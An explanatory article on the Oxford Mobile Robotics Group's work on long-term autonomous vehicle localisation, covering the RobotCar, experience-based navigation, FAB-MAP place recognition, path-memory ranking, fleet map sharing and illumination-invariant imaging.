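# The Oxford Mobile Robotics Group on Long-Term Autonomy and Perception Failure

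## The Oxford group and the problem of a changing road

The Mobile Robotics Group was a research group in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford. It built vehicles that use onboard cameras, lasers and radar to work out where they are and what is around them, without beacons or guide wires along the road. Paul Newman led the group, later with Ingmar Posner, and it grew into the Oxford Robotics Institute. Much of its work on road vehicles concerned how a car that has learned a street in June can recognise it in January, in the dark, or after roadworks.

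### People, vehicles and money

Newman earned his first degree in engineering at Oxford and a doctorate in autonomous navigation at the University of Sydney. He then worked in commercial sub-sea navigation, where GPS is no help because its signals do not travel through water, and later on land and sub-sea robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He returned to Oxford in early 2003, according to his Oxford Robotics Institute biography.

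The university's accounts give different dates for the group's founding. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Robotics Institute wins prestigious Queen's Anniversary Prize* traces the Institute back to a single research group in 2003 and dates its independence to 2016. The Mobile Robotics Group dates itself from 2005, when Newman became a university lecturer. Posner arrived the same year, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxbotica*, a case study for the national assessment of research. The University of Oxford's *Creating vehicles that drive themselves* dates the change to an institute to 2017, but *Department of Engineering Science News* (2016), from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, had already reported it alongside news from the autumn of 2016. So 2003 and 2016 are the safer dates. Newman and Posner founded Oxbotica, which now trades as Oxa, to sell the group's software.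 Oxford University Innovation (2014), the university's commercialisation company, announced the firm on 3 November 2014.

Doctoral students did much of the work. Winston Churchill, Chris Linegar, Ian Baldwin and Colin McManus worked with Newman on how a vehicle keeps track of its position. Hugo Grimmett and Rohan Paul worked with Posner and Rudolph Triebel on how a robot recognises objects and whether it can tell when it has misidentified one. Will Maddern, who came from Brisbane in 2012, led the project that produced the group's best-known car.

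The group's first machines were small. The newsletter of Begbroke Science Park, the site near Oxford to which the group moved, listed three of them: Homer, Lisa and Marge. Churchill's undergraduate project was to teach Marge to follow paths with a single camera. The group later acquired the Wildcat, a Bowler off-road car that engineers at the defence company BAE Systems had converted for computer control. The conversion followed more than five years of research, according to Eureka's *BAE systems unveils wildcat robotic vehicle in Oxford*. The group took delivery in late 2010, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Survey*, and used the car mainly to survey the places where its robots would later have to navigate.

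The group then built the RobotCar, a Nissan LEAF electric car modified so that a computer in the boot could control everything from the steering to the indicators. Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues list its sensors in *1 Year, 1000km*: a forward-facing three-lens camera, three fisheye cameras covering the rest of the circle, two lasers that each scan a single flat slice of the surroundings, a third laser for detecting obstacles ahead, and a unit combining GPS with motion sensors. A person sat at the wheel. When the car recognised a stretch of road, it offered to take over through a prompt on an iPad, and the driver could regain control by touching the brake. Wilton, in *8 things about Oxford's driverless tech*, put the cost of the system at about £5,000, and the team hoped that one able to drive "some of the time in some of the places" might eventually cost £100. That hope partly explains why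 so much of the research used cameras, which are cheap.

Wilton dates the car's first demonstration to February 2014, which must be a mistake, since *UK's RobotCar demonstrated* (2013) describes it a year earlier, on private roads at Begbroke. Sources disagree about when the car first drove on a public road. The Science Museum Group's *Nissan Leaf RobotCar autonomous vehicle* gives 13 June 2013 and the university's case study also gives 2013, but the Mobile Robotics Group gives 2014. Pembroke College's *Pioneering Robotic Car Technology* still described the car as confined to private roads when the government announced that public testing would open in January 2015. The Science Museum's date is the most specific, and the car is now in its collection.

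The main funder was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the British public body that funds university engineering. It gave Newman a personal fellowship for "Lifelong Infrastructure Free Navigation" and later a larger programme grant. BAE Systems and Nissan were partners in the vehicle work, according to the University of Oxford's *Robot car to cut jams & prangs*. V-CHARGE, a European Union project on electric cars that park and charge themselves, also funded the recognition work. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored Baldwin's doctorate.

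### How a vehicle finds its place on a map

Localisation means working out a vehicle's position and heading relative to a stored map. GPS alone is not enough, because tall buildings block or reflect the signals, and even under a clear sky the position is not accurate enough to steer by. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *How RobotCar works* adds that even a perfect GPS fix would give the car no information about its surroundings.

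A camera-based system starts from features, which are small, distinctive patches of an image, such as the corner of a window frame, that software can find again in another picture. The software summarises the pattern of light and dark around each feature as a string of numbers called a descriptor. A feature whose three-dimensional position is known is called a landmark.

A camera with two lenses a known distance apart can measure depth, because a nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. The distance to an object equals the focal length (in pixels) times the gap between the lenses, divided by the shift. The outer lenses of the RobotCar's main camera are 24 centimetres apart, so a window corner 10 metres away shifts by roughly 24 pixels and one 50 metres away by fewer than 5. A one-pixel error hardly matters at 10 metres, but at 50 metres it changes the landmark's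 estimated distance by 10 metres or so.

The software then compares the descriptors in the live image with those of the landmarks that should be in view, and pairs the closest. Some pairs will be wrong, since one sash window looks much like the next. The usual method is therefore to take a few pairs at random, calculate where the camera would have to be for them to be right, and count how many of the other pairs fit that position. After many such draws, the software keeps the position that fits the most pairs and adjusts it until the landmarks, projected into the live image, fall as close as possible to their matching features. Three correct pairs are in principle enough to fix a stereo camera's position and heading, but working systems need more because a few wrong pairs can agree by chance. The software that does this is called the localiser, and it reports a failure if too few pairs agree.

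The same method works without a map. Visual odometry matches each image against the previous one, estimates how far the vehicle moved between them, and adds up these estimates, so their errors accumulate too. An uncorrected heading error of one degree puts the estimated position 1.7 metres, or half a lane, to one side after 100 metres of road. Maddern and colleagues found their visual odometry accurate over hundreds of metres but prone to drift over longer distances.

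Drift matters most when a vehicle maps a place for the first time, because it has no stored map to match against. It may drive round a block and return to its starting point, but estimate that it is several metres away. Loop closing corrects this by recognising that the vehicle has been there before, treating the two positions as the same, and spreading the accumulated error back around the loop. Place recognition alone does not give a precise position. It finds the stored image that most resembles the live one, which may show that the car is outside the post office but not which side of the white line it is on. A mistaken loop closure is worse than a missed one, because it merges two different streets and distorts the rest of the map to fit.

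### One street, three times

All of this depends on a landmark looking much the same next time. Appearance change is the difference in how a place looks to a sensor when the light, weather or season changes, or after building work.

Suppose a car maps a street of stone-fronted shops at noon on a clear summer day. Its landmarks are window corners, shop lettering, the ends of painted road lines, and many points where a railing's shadow crosses the pavement. The shadow points are unreliable because they will have moved within the hour.

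When the car returns at dusk in rain, the shadows have gone. The camera needs a longer exposure in poor light, so the car's movement smears fine detail, and raindrops on the lens blur patches of the image. The wet road reflects headlamps and lit windows, producing many sharp features that do not correspond to fixed points in the street. The window corners have not moved, but their descriptors have changed because the stone is now dark and the glass bright, the reverse of noon.

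Snow hides the road lines and kerbs and leaves almost nothing to match on the ground, which supplied many of the nearest and therefore most accurately placed landmarks. Ledges and signs acquire new edges, and the trees have lost the leaves they had in June. A human visitor would still recognise the street at once from the shape of the buildings, but the localiser compares shapes only after it has matched individual landmarks, and it finds too few matches.

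Visual odometry can get a car through a short bad stretch, such as a dazzling junction, until the landmarks start to match again, but not through a whole snowy day. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Experience-based Navigation* describes systems that assume a static appearance as brittle, and notes that change happens over minutes, hours, days and months. McManus (2014), in *Learning Place-Dependant Features For Long-Term Vision-Based Localisation*, distinguishes short-term change, from lighting and weather, from slower seasonal change. The kind of change matters in practice because dusk and winter recur, whereas a redeveloped junction does not go back to what it was.

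Lasers avoid part of the difficulty because they supply their own light and measure distance, so their readings are alike at noon and midnight. Baldwin (2012), in *Large-Scale Urban Localisation with a Pushbroom LIDAR*, used laser scanners on the Wildcat ("LIDAR" is laser ranging). As the vehicle drove, he assembled the scans into a strip of three-dimensional points and slid that strip over a stored survey until the two agreed best. He reported that the vehicle stayed localised over many months and many kilometres. In busy town centres, however, errors in the laser-based estimate of the car's speed distorted the strip and could make localisation fail, and plain stretches of road offered little shape to match. The camera researchers instead kept several records of the same street under different conditions, a collection that Churchill and Newman called the plastic map.

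### Losing the way and misreading the scene

The Mobile Robotics Group describes its purpose as answering two questions, "Where am I?" and "What surrounds me?" A vehicle can get either one wrong while getting the other right. It may locate itself to within a few centimetres but mistake a cyclist for a bollard, or it may detect every pedestrian in the street but locate itself one street over.

The two failures affect each other. The RobotCar's designers gave it a prior map of things that seldom move, such as traffic lights, signs and kerbs, to direct its search for them, so a car that has lost its position searches in the wrong place. Detection errors have a weaker effect on localisation, but a detector that mistakes a parked van for a building can add landmarks to the map that will be gone once the van leaves.

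Localisation failures are also easier to detect than recognition failures. Hundreds of landmarks must be consistent with a single position, and when they are not, the system can report that it is lost. This check can fail on a long terrace of identical houses, where the system may be confident of a position that is one house out. Recognition has no equivalent check, because a picture of a cyclist mislabelled "bollard" contains no similar set of landmarks to test the label against.

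A laser on the RobotCar scanned an 85-degree field ahead 13 times a second and detected obstacles up to 50 metres away. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels about a metre between scans and reaches an object at that range in a little under four seconds. The laser can detect an object, but identifying it, and so judging whether it may step into the road, requires a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes.

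Engineers build a classifier from training data rather than writing its rules by hand. The data here are thousands of images or laser scans that people have labelled "pedestrian", "car" or "background", and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers fit the labels. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training data were walking in daylight, a figure under an umbrella at dusk differs from most of the examples, so rain that makes the localiser fail may make the classifier fail too. A typical classifier always returns one of its classes, with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and cannot answer "none of these".

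A detector makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, which may make a car brake hard for a shadow. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there. Suppose a traffic-light detector examines 1,000 image patches, of which 100 contain a light. It reports 90 lights and is right about 80 of them, so it makes 10 false positives and 20 false negatives. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent. Recall is the share of the real lights that it found, 80 out of 100. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never reported anything would still be right about 900 of the 1,000 patches. Engineers can usually trade precision against recall by moving the threshold, the level of confidence at which the detector makes a report. A lower threshold catches more lights but produces more false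 positives.

Precision and recall count a classifier's mistakes but do not measure how confident it was when it made them. In *Knowing When We Don't Know*, Grimmett, Paul and colleagues argued that this is a serious omission for a robot making dangerous decisions. Suppose two detectors make the same 30 errors in the example above, one with a confidence of 0.99 and the other with a confidence of 0.55. Their precision and recall are identical. A car programmed to slow down, look again or call on its driver whenever confidence falls below 0.8 would do so in all 30 cases with the second detector and in none with the first. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2015) called a classifier "introspective" if its confidence is appropriate to its chance of being right.

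## Building a map from stored experiences

In *Practice Makes Perfect* (2012), Churchill and Newman proposed handling appearance change by keeping each appearance as a separate record, an "experience", and noting only where two records show the same spot. They argued against adding landmarks to a single map, because a map that worked in every condition would have to hold the landmarks for all of them. The method became known as experience-based navigation, and the Oxford Robotics Institute lists a longer journal account of it from 2013.

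### What the system stores

Visual odometry supplies the data for the map. It runs on every stereo image pair while the vehicle is moving, and for each pair it creates a node for the camera's pose at that instant. It links the node to the previous one by six numbers, three for the distance moved and three for the change in roll, pitch and yaw. It attaches each new landmark to the node where it first appeared, and stores its position relative to that node.

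An experience is a stretch of this output that the system has kept. It may cover anything from a few metres to a whole lap of a site. Nothing in it has global coordinates. To find where a landmark attached to node 40 lies from node 45, the software applies the five links between them in turn. Drift makes the result inaccurate over a long chain, but a vehicle needs accurate geometry only for what it can see, which is seldom many nodes away. In a second paper that year, *Continually Improving Large Scale Long Term Visual Navigation of a Vehicle*, Churchill and Newman explained that the software never alters a saved experience. Later visits neither add landmarks to it nor correct its positions, so the plastic map grows only by gaining whole experiences.

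### When the system saves a new experience

Each experience has its own localiser, which searches the live images for the landmarks stored around its last known position in that experience. It returns either the nearest stored node or "lost". The localisers are independent, so a multi-core computer can run them in parallel.

The engineer chooses a number N, the fewest successful localisers that the system will accept. The system then repeats this cycle for every frame, meaning every pair of stereo images:

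1. Run visual odometry on the new frame.
2. Find the experiences that cover the current area and run their localisers on the frame.
3. Count the localisers that succeed.
4. If the count is below N, save the odometry output for this frame in a new experience, starting one if none is open.
5. If the count is N or more, discard the odometry output. If a new experience is open, close it and add it to the plastic map.

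On the first drive the plastic map is empty, so the count of successful localisers is always zero and the system saves the whole route. With N set to 2, it must also save the whole second drive, even if nothing has changed, because a single stored experience can supply only one successful localiser. The second copy gives some protection, since one localiser can still track the position if the other fails or goes wrong.

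The system saves a new experience only when too few landmarks match, and it does not measure how much a street has changed. Churchill and Newman contrasted this with RatSLAM, an earlier system by Milford and Wyeth that also stored "experiences" but created a new one whenever the scene looked different.

### The test for being lost

The method therefore depends on detecting when a localiser has failed. In Churchill and Newman's system, a localiser must match at least 5 per cent of the landmarks it searched for, and its estimate of the movement since the previous frame must be within 15 per cent of the estimate from visual odometry. A localiser that fails either condition is lost until something else gives it a new starting position.

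The first condition detects when a street no longer resembles the stored record. The second detects when the localiser has found enough matches but the wrong ones. For example, if it matches a window to the next one along a terrace, its position estimate jumps by the width of a house when the car has moved only about a foot. Visual odometry uses no stored map, so an outdated map cannot affect it.

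In Churchill and Newman's trial the vehicle covered 37 kilometres in about 136,000 frames, or some 27 centimetres a frame, so a tolerance of 15 per cent amounts to about 4 centimetres. The odometry's own error was about as large, with a mean of 4.2 centimetres a frame along the worst axis when they compared it with the vehicle's inertial navigation system. The localiser and the odometry work from the same live images by the same method, so they probably make many of the same errors, and comparing them cannot expose an error that both share.

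### A worked example

Suppose N is 2 and the plastic map holds three experiences of one street: A from a sunny noon, B from a cloudy morning and C from a wet afternoon. C begins a little way down the street. The car returns on a dull day, when a tall delivery lorry is parked halfway along. The table covers seven frames taken a few metres apart.

| Frame | A (sun) | B (cloud) | C (rain) | Successes | Odometry output |
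|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | succeeds | not running | 2 | discard |
| 2 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 3 | discard |
| 3 | lost | succeeds | succeeds | 2 | discard |
| 4 | lost | succeeds | lost | 1 | save in new experience D |
| 5 | lost | succeeds | lost | 1 | save in D |
| 6 | succeeds | succeeds | lost | 2 | discard; add D to the map |
| 7 | succeeds | succeeds | lost | 2 | discard |

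At frame 3 the lorry hides most of the shopfronts that supplied A's landmarks. A's localiser matches 18 of the 500 landmarks it searches for, or 3.6 per cent, so it is lost. At frame 4 C's localiser matches 40 of 500, or 8 per cent, and passes the first condition. But it calculates that the car has moved 38 centimetres since the previous image, which is 27 per cent more than the 30 centimetres given by the odometry, so it is lost too. B's landmarks are mostly on the other side of the road, and its localiser succeeds throughout.

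Only one localiser succeeds at frame 4 and the system requires two (N = 2), so it saves what the camera sees from then until A's localiser recovers at frame 6. If N had been 1, it would have saved nothing. The new experience, D, permanently records the street with a lorry in it, so it will help only if the lorry is there again.

### Linking experiences without shared coordinates

The example does not explain how C's localiser knew when to start or how A's recovered. Adding up movements cannot convert a position in one experience into a position in another, because each experience has its own starting point and accumulated errors. Churchill and Newman instead used what they called "places".

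A place is a set of nodes, taken from different experiences, that show the same physical spot. When a live frame localises in several experiences, as at frame 2, the system groups the nearest node from each. The group records only that these nodes belong together. If a later frame produces a group that shares a node with an existing one, the system merges the two. So if one frame links experience A to experience B, and another links the same node of B to C, then A and C are also linked, although no frame matched both. This is useful because a sunny experience and a wet one may have almost nothing in common while each overlaps with a cloudy one.

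Before each frame, the system looks up the places containing the nodes that its successful localisers have just reached. If one of these places also contains a node from an experience that is not running, the localiser for that experience starts at that node. Lost localisers make the same check from time to time, which is how B's localiser could restart A's at frame 6. The system creates a place whenever it begins a new experience, joining the first new node to the nodes where localisers last succeeded. On the next drive down this street, B's localiser will reach that place and start D's.

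The weakness is that the system links two experiences only when one drive happens to match both at the same moment. Without the link, a lost localiser stays lost and the system saves a stretch of road it may already have. In the second paper, Churchill and Newman therefore added a step between drives that used stored GPS positions to guess which old nodes lay near each new one. The software then matched the new images against a short run of old ones on either side of the guess and linked the closest match.

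They reran the same trial data with N at 1. The original method saved 23.4 per cent of all odometry output, and the version with the extra step saved 17.1 per cent. With N at 2, the figures were 26.5 and 21.2 per cent. Using GPS links without the image matching gave results between the two, probably because GPS positions recorded months apart are not quite consistent. A version that could start localisers but never restart them saved 34.9 per cent with N at 1, so the links considerably reduce how much output is saved.

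### Recognising a place from nothing

Links can't help when every localiser is lost, as may happen after a snowfall or on a new road, because no localiser has a position to pass on. The vehicle then continues on odometry alone and saves everything. To recover, it needs place recognition from a separate program, the external loop closer.

*FAB-MAP* (Cummins and Newman, 2008) describes a program the group had already built, which compares images by the kinds of features they contain and ignores how the features are arranged. It sorts the features in an image into about 11,000 types, or "visual words", such as the top left corner of a window, and reduces the image to a list of the words present. The words came from 2,800 training images, taken ten metres apart along 28 kilometres of city streets.

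Visual words tend to occur together. A window produces several at once, so a program that treated each as a separate clue would be far too confident. FAB-MAP therefore learns from the training images which words occur together, and links each word to the one other word that best predicts it. Under this model, a group of five window words was 4,778 times more likely to appear together than if the words were independent.

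FAB-MAP describes each place on its map by the probability, for each word, that something there produces that word. The program calculates how likely a new image would be at each mapped place and combines this with where the vehicle probably was. It assumes that the vehicle is equally likely to have stayed put, moved one place forward or moved one place back. Where the next place along is unknown, it assigns nine-tenths of the probability of moving there to a new place and spreads the rest over the whole map.

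That gives a ranking of known places, but the best match on the map may still be wrong, since the vehicle may be somewhere it has never been. FAB-MAP has to estimate how likely the image would be in a place that is not on the map. It cannot list all such places, so it uses the 2,800 training images as a sample of them:

P(A | image) = P(image | A) × P(A) ÷ [sum over mapped places of P(image | place) × P(place) + P(new) × average of P(image | sample place)]

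Suppose the prior probability of being back at place A is 0.01, that of being somewhere new is 0.3, and no other mapped place fits the image. If the image shows an unusual shopfront, it may be 10,000 times more likely at A than at the average sample place. The probability of A is then 100 ÷ (100 + 0.3), or 99.7 per cent. If the image shows a plain brick wall, it may be only 20 times more likely at A, because many of the samples also contain brick walls. The probability of A is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 40 per cent, even though the wall may match the stored image perfectly. Cummins and Newman also damped the calculation slightly, so in practice the program needed two or three matching images in a row.

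They accepted a match only if its probability was above 99 per cent. The program found 48 per cent of the possible matches on a route through New College, chosen for its repeating cloister arches, and 37 per cent on city-centre roads on a bright, windy day. It made no false matches on either route. It accepted some pairs of images that had only 8 per cent of their words in common and rejected others that shared nearly half. Its worst errors involved things missing from the training images. Two different sets of iron railings looked like the same place, as did two streets where the same truck had appeared, but neither pair reached the threshold.

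The method was harder to extend to long distances. Cummins and Newman (2010), in *Appearance-only SLAM at large scale with FAB-MAP 2.0*, reported a much faster version, which took an average of 14 milliseconds to update its estimate for each image on a 1,000-kilometre drive. With no false matches allowed, it found only 3.1 per cent of the possible matches on that drive, much of which was on featureless motorway, compared with 48.5 per cent on a 70-kilometre route.

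Cummins and Newman pointed out that a vehicle takes several images as it passes a known place and needs to recognise only one of them. For a vehicle that is completely lost, that is a fair defence of FAB-MAP's missed matches. Churchill and Newman still judged FAB-MAP too likely to miss a match to be much use for routinely restarting single localisers, so they relied on links. The two methods do fit together in one respect, because a localiser that FAB-MAP starts in the wrong street should soon fail the lost test. A false match can therefore do less damage to the plastic map than to a map that merges the two streets immediately.

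### Fifty-three drives round Begbroke

Churchill and Newman tested the method with the Wildcat at Begbroke Science Park. Over three months they made 53 drives of about 0.7 kilometres each, 47 round an outer loop and then six round an inner loop that shared part of the same road. They drove in different weather and at various times between morning and evening, and measured how much of each drive's odometry output the system saved.

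The share of each drive that the system saved fell roughly as one over the number of drives, to about a tenth by the tenth drive. Unfamiliar conditions interrupted the decline. On the fourth or fifth drive, the vehicle encountered strong shadows for the first time and localisation failed in several spots. The largest jump came around visits 35 to 38, when the group first drove at dusk, in light rain and with standing water on the road. After those visits, the system again saved little or nothing until the first drive round the inner loop. On that drive, the localisers succeeded until the vehicle turned onto the new road, and the system then saved everything until the loop closer fired.

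The falling curve depends partly on the order of the drives. Churchill and Newman tested this by moving the ten most surprising outer drives and the six inner ones to the front and running the system again. The amount saved stayed high until about visit 18, then dropped sharply. This suggests that the system does learn a route's usual range of appearances, and that how long this takes depends on when the unusual days occur. Gadd and Newman (2016) later had vehicles in a fleet share their experiences, so that the others could use what one car recorded on its first wet evening.

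Churchill and Newman tested whether the system needed several experiences by giving it just one earlier drive as its map, trying every other drive as the map, and averaging the results. The system saved 65.8 per cent of its output, so it was lost about two-thirds of the time, and no single drive made a particularly good map for the rest. Some of these failures occurred because the paired drives took different loops, but only about a fifth of the possible pairs did so. With the growing plastic map and N set to 1, the system saved 23.4 per cent of its output over the whole trial, including the first drive, which it had to save in full.

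They also ran the system on sunny drives alone and on overcast drives alone, leaving out the dusk and inner-loop drives. It soon had all the experiences it needed for overcast days, but on sunny days it kept saving a little more each time, which Churchill and Newman attributed to shadows. They suggested that shadows would affect a laser scanner less. In *Leveraging Experience for Large-Scale LIDAR Localisation in Changing Cities*, Maddern, Pascoe and Newman later applied the idea of stored experiences to laser maps from drives in different conditions.

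The system kept up with the vehicle. On familiar stretches of the first inner-loop drive, it averaged 53 milliseconds a frame, with an average of seven localisers succeeding. Churchill and Newman gave the overall processing rate as 15 frames a second, which allows 67 milliseconds for each. To reach this speed, they used a simple descriptor that an ordinary processor can compare very quickly, and spread the localisers over the 16 logical cores of the Wildcat's computer, which was powerful for a car at the time.

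### What failure can and cannot teach

Storing a new record only when matching fails has the advantage that nobody has to predict which changes will matter, and the system keeps many records of a difficult corner and few of an easy one. It also treats sudden and gradual change alike. Whether a hedge grows over two months or a contractor cuts it down in a morning, the system waits until it can no longer match the scene and then makes a new record.

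But the system learns only from failures it detects, and the researchers fixed the thresholds for the two conditions that detect them. They used the same 5 and 15 per cent at noon and dusk and gave no results for other values. A stricter test would produce more false alarms, each of which uses some storage, but a looser one would accept some wrong positions, which is more serious because the system then saves nothing where it needs a new record. A wrong position can also spread. If two localisers are counted as successful at once and one is in the wrong place, the system links two different places and later uses that link to start other localisers. The published method creates and merges places but has no step for removing a bad one.

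The Begbroke results do not show how often this happened. The amount of output saved counts only the failures the system reported, so a localiser that was wrong but passed the test counted as a success. Churchill and Newman checked the odometry against the inertial system but published no comparable check of the localisers' positions. The trial also did not measure how well a real loop closer would do, because they arranged for the loop-closure signal to arrive at 14 set points on each loop, about 50 metres apart.

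In the car park at Begbroke, the system detects its failures correctly but learns nothing useful from them. The parked cars change daily, so an experience recorded one day seldom matches what the system sees the next day. Fallen leaves and intricate shadows cause much the same problem on a stretch of road under overhanging trees. The cars, leaves and shadows still help the odometry, which needs features to last only from one image to the next.

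Churchill and Newman held that the number of experiences a place needs "tends to a constant", and that they need not worry about deleting any, because each one captures a distinct appearance. The evidence supports the first claim for most of the route, at least over three months that included no snow and not every season. In the car park, however, every experience is distinct and most will never be useful again. The map therefore stores the most experiences for the places that cause the most failures, whether or not those experiences help, and the computation required grows with them. Linegar, Churchill and Newman addressed this problem in *Work Smart, Not Hard* (2015). An experience also covers only the path the vehicle drove when recording it. In *Know Your Limits* (2015), Churchill, Tong and colleagues added to such maps an estimate of how well the localiser would perform around that path.

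### One map or many

A single fused map would avoid some of this. It stores each landmark once, whereas the plastic map may store the same window corner in a dozen experiences. It can also combine matches that would be too few on their own. If three localisers each find a dozen good matches and need more than that to pass, all three fail. A map that held all three sets of landmarks in common coordinates would provide three dozen matches for estimating one position.

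Such a map is hard to build because putting the noon and dusk landmarks into the same coordinates requires matching noon images to dusk images, and those are the matches that fail. A mistake there distorts the map for every later visit. Churchill and Newman also expected a map that kept accumulating landmarks to become "bloated" with features that have no relevance to one another. Some fused systems limit their growth. Konolige and Bowman, working indoors, capped the number of views stored at each point and deleted some while trying to keep the rest varied. That would suit a car park better than keeping everything, but it might delete the only record of a rare condition such as snow.

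The Begbroke trial compared the plastic map with a map made from one drive and never updated, and the plastic map easily did better. A fused map that took in new landmarks on each visit would have been a stronger baseline, but Churchill and Newman argued against that approach without testing it. The stronger evidence for their method comes from practical use. According to *Experience Based Localisation* (2019), a case study from the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds new technology for the British military, Oxbotica used the technique in 2017 to drive autonomously on and off the road, with low-cost stereo cameras as the only sensors for localisation and navigation. This is the funder's own account of a demonstration, but it does show the method working outside the science park where the group developed it.

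## Choosing which experiences to recall, and localising at night

Each experience added to the plastic map makes it more likely that one of them resembles the street as it looks today, but it also gives the software one more to search before the next frame arrives. Churchill and Newman used 16 processor cores to keep up, which is more than most cars can spare.

In *Work Smart, Not Hard*, Linegar and colleagues limited the number of matching attempts per frame to the number of cores multiplied by the number of rounds of matching that fit into the time available. With two cores and one round, the software can try two nodes, and one success is enough to keep the car localised. Many more nodes may lie nearby, but most of them cannot match, because the system saved each experience only when the existing ones had failed.

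Earlier systems kept the search short by deleting experiences. RatSLAM, for example, removed them at random once they became too dense. Linegar and colleagues objected that a deletion rule has to distinguish outdated experiences from those that are only temporarily irrelevant, since a map should not lose its wet-weather experiences because it has not rained for a fortnight. They instead kept every experience and changed the order in which the system searched them.

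### Ranking experiences by past success

The simplest way to order the nodes is by distance from the car's estimated position, closest first. This works fairly well because point features match poorly from even a slightly different viewpoint, but it doesn't account for the weather. The researchers found no simple measure of image similarity that ranked the nodes accurately in the time available.

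They instead used the car's past drives. On each drive, the software records the sequence of nodes that the car localised against, called a path, and the paths from all drives make up the "path memory". The car localises mostly against sunny nodes on a sunny drive and wet nodes on a wet one, so two nodes that share many paths probably show the street in similar conditions, even though nobody has labelled the weather.

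To rank the candidate nodes ahead, the software combines the node it is matching now with its recent successes and failures:

score of candidate = prior × product over recent attempts of (θ if the attempt succeeded, 1 − θ if it failed)

The prior is the number of paths that link the current node to the candidate, plus one, divided by the sum of this quantity over all candidates. For each recent attempt, θ is the number of paths that link the node tried to the candidate, plus one, divided by the sum over all recent attempts. Adding one prevents a pair of nodes that have never occurred together from making the whole score zero.

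Suppose four sunny drives and four wet drives have gone down a street. The car is now matched to a node that all four wet drives used, but only two of the sunny ones. Just before that, it matched a node that only the sunny drives had used and failed to match one that only the wet drives had used. The two candidates ahead are a sunny node, used on all four sunny drives, and a wet node, used on all four wet ones. Based on the current node alone, the priors are 3/8 for the sunny node and 5/8 for the wet one. The recent attempts contribute 5/9 × 3/9 × 8/9, or 0.165, for the sunny node, and 1/11 × 5/11 × 6/11, or 0.023, for the wet one. Multiplying these by the priors gives scores of 0.062 and 0.014, so the software tries the sunny node first, even though its prior is lower.

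Failures count as evidence too, which helps when the weather changes suddenly. If the sun comes out, nodes recorded in cloudy weather start to fail, their scores fall over several frames, and the software tries others. The car relies on odometry in the meantime. The formula treats recent attempts as independent, which Linegar and colleagues acknowledged is a simplification, since neighbouring attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

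They compared the two rankings on three sets of journeys. The first covered 75 kilometres round the loop at Begbroke, the second covered 56 kilometres on a 2.2-kilometre route in central Oxford, filmed from the handlebars of a bicycle, and the third covered 76 kilometres on a longer city route in the Wildcat. They divided each set into five groups, built a map and path memory from four of them, and tested localisation on the fifth without adding to the map. They repeated this with each group as the test group. They measured failure as the probability of travelling more than 10 metres without a successful localisation, although Linegar's later thesis gives 5 metres for what appear to be the same graphs.

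With two cores at Begbroke, ranking by distance got worse as the map grew, while ranking by path memory got better. Path memory reduced the probability of failure by up to a factor of five. It performed about as well on two cores as distance ranking did on four, and it took no more than half a millisecond to calculate. In central Oxford the two rankings performed equally well with about six or more cores, because the car had driven each street fewer times and so had fewer experiences to choose from.

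The tests lasted only two or three months, and for most test drives the map included drives made later. They therefore show that the software can choose well among conditions it has already stored, but give little evidence of how it would perform in a new season.

### Sharing experiences across a fleet

Several cars on the same streets will collect far more experiences than one, and many will be duplicates. In *Checkout My Map*, Gadd and Newman (2016) borrowed a solution from version control, which programmers use to combine their changes to shared code on a central server.

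Each car uploads its map after a drive. The server splits the map into continuous segments and tries to localise each one in the master map, using the same localiser as the cars. It discards the segments that match and adds the rest. Before its next drive, each car downloads either the whole master map or a selection from it.

Gadd and Newman tested this on 100 kilometres of driving round Begbroke, by day and night, over one month. They built the map in 3.6 hours by dividing the drives among several processes and merging the results, compared with 12.4 hours when processing the drives one after another. That is 29 per cent of the time, although a caption in the paper calls it a saving of 29 per cent. The merged map had about two-thirds as many nodes, yet the vehicle was unlocalised for 22 per cent of the time on test drives, against 32 per cent with the ordinary map.

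The better localisation was unexpected, since merging was meant to save time and space. Gadd and Newman suggested that one bad match can corrupt an ordinary map and affect every drive processed after it, whereas separate maps confine the error. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, false links in the plastic map make localisation worse.

Gadd and Newman also tried sending each car only what it was likely to need. Selecting nodes recorded within three hours of the planned time of day reduced the download to about 80 per cent of the full map. Keeping only the half of the paths most used at that hour reduced it to 75 per cent for one car and 67 per cent for the other, with slightly more long failures. Time of day is a reasonable guide to the light within a month, but it would fail over longer periods because an afternoon in December looks very different from one in June. They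 simulated the fleet by dividing the RobotCar's drives between two virtual robots, so they did not test whether cars with different cameras can share a map.

### Reducing the effect of sunlight

Neither ranking nor sharing helps when every stored experience was recorded by day and the car is making its first drive at night. In *Vision-Only Localisation Under Extreme Appearance Change*, Linegar (2016) made a separate map from each of 22 drives of a 10-kilometre city route, in sun, cloud, rain, snow and darkness, and localised all the other drives in each map. With ordinary point features, localisation failures longer than 20 metres covered 50.9 per cent of the route on average, and about 90 per cent when a daytime drive was localised in a night map.

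By day, shadows cause many of the failures, and a car cannot practically store an experience for every angle of the sun. *Illumination Invariant Imaging* (Maddern, Stewart and colleagues, 2014) removes much of the effect of lighting from the image before matching. Its method converts an ordinary colour image to a single-channel one, using a model of how the camera responds to light.

The model treats daylight as black-body radiation, the glow of a hot object, whose colour depends only on its temperature. A sunlit patch of road and a shaded one then differ in the brightness and the colour temperature of the light that falls on them. The logarithm of each colour channel is, to a good approximation, the sum of a brightness term, a term for the surface, and a term inversely proportional to temperature times wavelength. The following combination cancels the brightness and temperature terms:

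new pixel value = log(green) − α log(blue) − (1 − α) log(red)

Brightness cancels because the two subtracted weights add up to one. Temperature cancels if α satisfies 1/λ(green) = α/λ(blue) + (1 − α)/λ(red), where λ is the wavelength at which each channel is most sensitive. For a camera with peaks at 470, 540 and 620 nanometres, α is about 0.46. The method needs no other number, and α can be calculated from the camera's specification.

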